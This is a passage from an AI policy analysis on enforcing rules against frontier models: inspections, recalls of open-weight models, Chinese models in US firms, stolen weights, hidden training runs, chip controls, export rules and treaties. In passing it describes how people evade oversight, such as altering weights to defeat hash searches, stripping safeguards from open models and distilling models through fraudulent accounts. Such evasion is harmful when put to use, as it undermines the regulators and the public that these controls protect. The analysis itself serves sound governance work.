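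People agree less about who should be in charge. In the Verasight poll, taken while Fable 5 was offline, 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to say. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% less, and that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to do the regulating. Yet 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). An agency that licensed independent experts to do the testing, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could satisfy both groups.

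## Can the rules be enforced against copied, hidden and foreign models?

Rules are easiest to enforce against a company that wants to obey them, keeps its model on its own servers and has offices an inspector can visit. Enforcement gets harder when strangers hold copies of the weights, when regulators don't know a model exists, or when the developer works in a country with different rules.

### Inspecting a company that cooperates

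Suppose inspectors visit the fictional Larkfield to check that the Heron model on its servers is the one it registered. They could compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one number in a file produces a different hash. Larkfield would submit Heron's hash when it registered the model, and the inspectors would recalculate it from the files Larkfield was using to answer customers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks model files this way. Larkfield would have to submit a new hash each time it updated Heron, and developers update their models often.

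The inspectors would check confinement by comparing the access logs with the approved accounts and trying to send data out of the building. A shutdown is harder to confirm, because they have to establish that Heron is not running. If they send it a question and get an error message, they know only that customers can't reach it. Larkfield's own staff might still be using it.

The inspectors would therefore need a list of every copy, including backups, and the scheduling records that show which program each chip was running. They could compare those records with the building's electricity use. If Larkfield reported 5,000 idle chips while the building was still drawing full power, it would have to explain the discrepancy. If it had moved the chips to another model, electricity use would not show whether that model was Heron under a new name, so the inspectors would have to examine the model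 itself.

Few agencies seem ready for this work. New York's AI office had only just begun hiring in September, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, is short of money. But the number of inspectors needed is small as long as the law covers only a few companies. Suppose that eight developers each get four visits a year from a team of five, and that each visit takes two weeks:

- 8 developers × 4 visits × 5 inspectors × 2 weeks = 320 inspector-weeks a year

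That is about seven full-time inspectors, if each works 45 weeks. The US programme for dangerous pathogens carries out nearly 200 inspections a year. Recruiting seven people is probably harder than paying them, since AI companies also want to hire people who understand large computing clusters.

Testing what a model can do takes time. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after the model's release. Because the model was open-weight, people had already had three weeks to download it. If it had only been hosted, a bad result could still have led to a recall.

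### What happens to a published model

Suppose that Larkfield had also published Heron's weights. Within days there would be copies on several hosting sites and many private drives, and users would start compressing Heron to fit smaller machines, training it on their own data, renaming it and uploading the results. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 such derivatives on the hosting site Hugging Face by March 2026. At one derivative per working day, an official would need more than 400 years to review them all.

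Hashes would identify only exact copies of Heron, since any change to the weights changes the hash. Some altered versions would be more dangerous than the original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from one of Z.ai's models for a few thousand dollars in computing.

Other copies would be hidden inside products. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what it presented as Japan's largest AI model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* recounts that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Without those files, the connection would have been much harder to establish. A company that ran a renamed Heron on its own servers would show customers only the model's answers, not its files.

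Some copies would end up on machines that no authority can see. More than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 can run models with about 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) without an outside server, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*.

The largest open models need far more hardware. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly twelve times the memory of the best-equipped of those laptops. One suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download Kimi K3 therefore can't run it on their own computers. They have to use hardware that belongs to a business, and an authority can find that business.

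For this reason, an order to withdraw Heron would still achieve something.

| Who receives the order | What they could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | New versions, technical support and its own hosted service | Every copy that other people hold |
| Hosting sites | Downloads of Heron and of any derivatives they recognise | Downloads from foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
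| Cloud providers | Heron running on rented hardware | Use on private hardware, and by customers who disguise what they run |
| Deployers | Products that contain Heron | Products whose makers don't know, or won't admit, that Heron is inside |

These orders would work fairly well against accidents. If Heron had misjudged a pressure setting at one vaccine plant, other plants would want to stop using it and would mostly obey. The orders would also cut off people who misuse the model deliberately but depend on somebody else to run it. A terrorist with a saved copy and the hardware to run it could keep using it. An authority that wants to keep a model away from such a person has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

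### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which had spread faster than anyone could track. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

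Nobody knows how common this is. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. Uren reports that 60% of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairs warn that such figures could drastically understate the total, because a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's billing records. The figures could also overstate it, since a service that lets customers switch models easily probably attracts people looking for low prices.

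*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report warns of several years of removal work and billions of dollars in costs to taxpayers, but in the report's foreword those figures describe what happened with earlier Chinese technology. A House committee warned about telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs believe the same pattern is emerging in AI. The foreword says that replacing an AI model "can take months of work" and that tracing a model's derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

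Both timescales are plausible. A company with good records might replace a model in months, but the whole economy could take years, largely because many companies would first have to find out which models they were running. Cursor already knows which models it runs, and it told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese ones because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

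The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. That would help with recalls of any model, because a hospital could check whether its software contained one that an authority had withdrawn. Like other registries, the list would depend on suppliers telling the truth.

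Another proposal is a national programme to develop American open-weight models. American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, so a cheap domestic substitute would make it much easier for companies to give up a Chinese model. But nobody could recall the American models either once their weights were published.

Uren finds the report rather vague about the security risks of using Chinese models, since any AI system might contain faults that ordinary tests miss. The report's evidence on crime is more relevant to lethal harm. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American government offices would not have hindered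 the attacker.

### How long a dangerous ability stays confined

Confining a hosted model is worth most while no open-weight model can do the same things. Several groups have estimated how long that lasts:

- Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September. It compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.
- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.
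- For the later GLM-5.3, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a gap of six to seven months in hacking.
- CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

Mozilla promotes open models, so it has some interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is not far from the others. According to the House report, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

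By these figures, keeping a dangerous hacking ability off the market delays its spread by about half a year. The delay is longer for people with little hardware. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

These estimates cover hacking and general ability. They don't measure how far open models trail in designing pathogens, which is the figure that would matter most for a law about mass deaths.

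A recall loses its value on a similar schedule. If an authority shut down the hosted Heron in March because it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and somebody published an equally capable model in September, keeping Heron offline after that would protect very few people.

### Stolen weights

A thief who steals Heron's weights can run the model as freely as someone who downloads a published one. But fewer people have a copy of a stolen model, and the thief has good reason to keep it that way. The police can arrest the thief and seize the computers, but they can't be sure they have found every copy, so Larkfield could never truthfully certify that a stolen model was gone.

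The thief still needs somewhere to run Heron. Cloud providers could search their machines for files that match Heron's hash, although changing a single number in the weights would defeat the search. If the thief sold access to the model, Larkfield could send it prompts and might recognise Heron from its answers. A thief who used Heron privately on a few rented servers would be much harder to find.

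A search is most likely to succeed in the first few days, before the thief has disguised the files and found hardware, so it depends on Larkfield noticing the theft and reporting it at once. Under California's SB 53, Larkfield would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or killed, and by then the thief could have had the model for months. LawAI's proposal to make developers report a theft when it happens would give cloud providers and the police a much better chance of finding the model.

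### Finding a hidden training run

A developer could also avoid the rules by training a dangerous model in secret. Suppose that it wanted to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, using chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

- 90 days ≈ 7.8 million seconds
- 10^26 operations ÷ (7.8×10^6 seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. A site using that much power would be hard to hide from the electricity company. The run would be easier to hide inside a large data centre that already had permission to operate, where its power use would look normal.

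Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to deal with this through the chips themselves. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, but AI chips are expensive, scarce and very hard to make. Many phones already have hardware that accepts only approved software and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* describes how similar features could control AI chips:

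- **Location:** a chip has a known location and can shut off if somebody moves it.
- **Approved connections:** a chip can exchange data only with other chips on a list, which limits how large a cluster anyone can assemble.
- **Metering:** a chip performs a set amount of work and then needs new permission to continue.
- **Attested training:** the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing that went into a model.

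With these controls, a developer could not secretly connect 32,000 chips that it was permitted to use only in small groups. A developer with permission to run a large cluster would have to keep renewing it, and an inspector could ask for proof of what the developer had trained.

Aguirre would require developers to report the computing used for any model above 10^25 operations in training, or 10^18 operations a second in use. They would give quarterly estimates at first and cryptographic proof later. He would also set hard caps, initially 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 a second.

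The caps are far too high to stop many of the models that might kill people. They are ten times the total at which the state laws begin to apply, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that lower total. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence and accepts that they might allow some powerful and dangerous systems. For a model that designs pathogens, the reports would help more than the caps, because officials would learn from the reports where to look.

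Metering could in principle stop a model on hardware that its developer doesn't control, which a recall order can't do. An authority would refuse to renew the permission. But the chip would have to recognise Heron to stop only Heron. Aguirre suggests that officials could rely on telemetry alone, without seeing data or models. This would protect privacy but wouldn't tell them which model a chip was running, so a targeted recall would require more intrusive monitoring.

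Controls of this kind also work only on chips that have them. Aguirre thinks that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, but somebody would have to activate it on millions of chips in many countries, and smugglers would not cooperate. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that a House committee said in April that China used "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get restricted AI chips.

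### The American rule on rented chips

The United States began to regulate the remote use of chips in November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, so some rented time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A Commerce Department rule against such rentals took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

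The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts to rent them to such a company. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

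The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The same assumptions about speed give an idea of what a company could train while staying below it:

- 750 chips × 4×10^14 operations per second = 3×10^17 operations per second
- 10^26 operations would take about 10.6 years
- 10^24 operations would take about 39 days

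The rule should therefore make it very hard to train a frontier-sized model on rented chips without a licence, but developers could still train many smaller models without one. A company could not avoid the rule simply by splitting a large run among several sites, because the threshold also covers linked data centres that share work.

This control is the closest American law comes to the monitoring that Aguirre wants, but it depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer is training. An American company could rent 30,000 chips in the same building to train a model on dangerous viruses, and the control would not require anyone to ask about the project. Officials could extend the customer checks to cover the purpose of very large training runs, since the data centres will already have staff and records for the existing checks.

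The rule may not survive a challenge in court. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The order against Fable 5 had a similar legal weakness.

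### Copying abilities and training more cheaply

A developer with too few chips can still use distillation to copy abilities from a stronger model. According to federal investigations cited in the House report, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American companies have tried to stop this but have not fully succeeded. In Albergotti's view, export controls have kept China from developing full frontier models but have not prevented efficient distilled ones.

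The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. As a rough estimate, chip controls seem to delay China by only months. They may still be worth having, since the gap might be much smaller if China had all the chips it wanted. But a developer that can copy an American model needs fewer of the restricted chips.

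The best place to stop distillation is probably the hosted model, where the developer can verify customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that ask huge numbers of systematic questions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can generate as many answers as they like on their own hardware without an account.

Better training methods create a similar problem more slowly. Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year:

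- 10^26 operations today ÷ 2^4 = about 6×10^24 operations after four years

By then, training an ability that now takes a frontier-sized run would fall below Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^25. Officials could lower the threshold, but each time they would have to watch more and smaller clusters. Aguirre acknowledges this, and that faster hardware would eventually bring individual chips under rules designed for data centres. Chip monitoring is therefore most useful for the newest abilities, and it gives governments only a few years to prepare before much smaller groups can train equally capable models.

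### Developers in other countries

Governments have some power over foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens. The EU regulates OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, because they offer their models there, and it can base fines on their worldwide turnover. A developer that depends on American and European customers would gain little by moving from California to a country without AI rules, because it would still have to meet American and European conditions to sell to those customers. It would also need chips, electricity and staff who were willing to move.

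The threat of losing a market is much weaker against a developer that gives its weights away. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. The listing didn't stop Z.ai from publishing the most capable open-weight hacking model to date, or Americans from downloading it. Congress could forbid American businesses to use such a model, as Gillian Hadfield's registration scheme would, but this would affect Z.ai only insofar as it hoped to earn money from those businesses.

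A government can also put pressure on the countries where developers work. The Commerce Department has said it may take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule. That could persuade a small country that hosts data centres for foreign customers, but it is less likely to persuade China, which has more ways to retaliate.

China may restrict its own developers without foreign pressure. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the government is moving towards a system in which developers may publish basic models freely, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in the country. If China adopts that system, the supply of powerful open models could shrink. But copies of models it has already exported would remain in use, and keeping a model inside China would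 not limit what the Chinese government did with it.

Aguirre argues that a ban in one country usually fails because developers can go elsewhere, so at least the United States and China would have to agree on the most important limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes itself as a preliminary sketch that draws heavily on earlier treaties. MIRI wrote it for a world whose leaders already accept the danger and did not expect governments to adopt it straight away. MIRI also warns that its staff are not policy experts and may have made mistakes.

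Any treaty of this kind would depend on verification. Each government would want proof that the others were not training models in secret, but would not want foreign inspectors reading its own models. Chips that reported their location and workload could partly satisfy both demands, because inspectors could check how much computing was done without seeing the weights or the data. Inspectors could also compare chip makers' sales records with the number of chips they counted in each country's declared data centres. If a manufacturer had shipped 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors found 70,000, the government would have to account for the other 30,000.

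This method works because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. It would become less reliable if a country built its own chip industry and kept its production figures secret. It would also miss a small model that could help design a pathogen, because training one might take too little computing power to reach any treaty limit.

### Would dangerous people ignore a licence?

A common objection to licensing is that it restrains only people who obey the law. In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) writes that licences and moratoriums are unlikely to accomplish much, partly because bad actors can ignore them. Byrd also distinguishes measures that work against poorly resourced offenders from those that would stop highly motivated, well-funded ones.

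The objection is convincing for many of the harms on Byrd's list, such as scams and fake videos, because people can cause them with cheap software that is already widely available. It is less convincing for the most capable models. A criminal who wants to use a frontier model for an attack can't normally train one, and has to use, steal or download one that somebody else has built. A licence can prevent that even if the criminal ignores it, as long as it stops the developer from publishing a dangerous model or guarding it badly.

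Aguirre uses the same fact to argue for regulating computing. Only a few large companies would have to follow the rules, and the chip makers could help enforce them. A rich government could still ignore a foreign licence, train a model in secret and defend its data centres, so licensing would have to rely on chip controls or a treaty to restrain such a government.

The South Korean bank attacks are a better example for the objectors. The attacker used a model that a Chinese developer had already published, and no South Korean or American licensing rule would have stopped the developer from publishing it. American licences can delay the spread of an ability only while American companies are ahead, and in hacking they are currently ahead by about four to seven months. That may be long enough to patch software but not to distribute a new vaccine, so a government would still need controls on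 laboratories and synthetic DNA to protect against pathogens.
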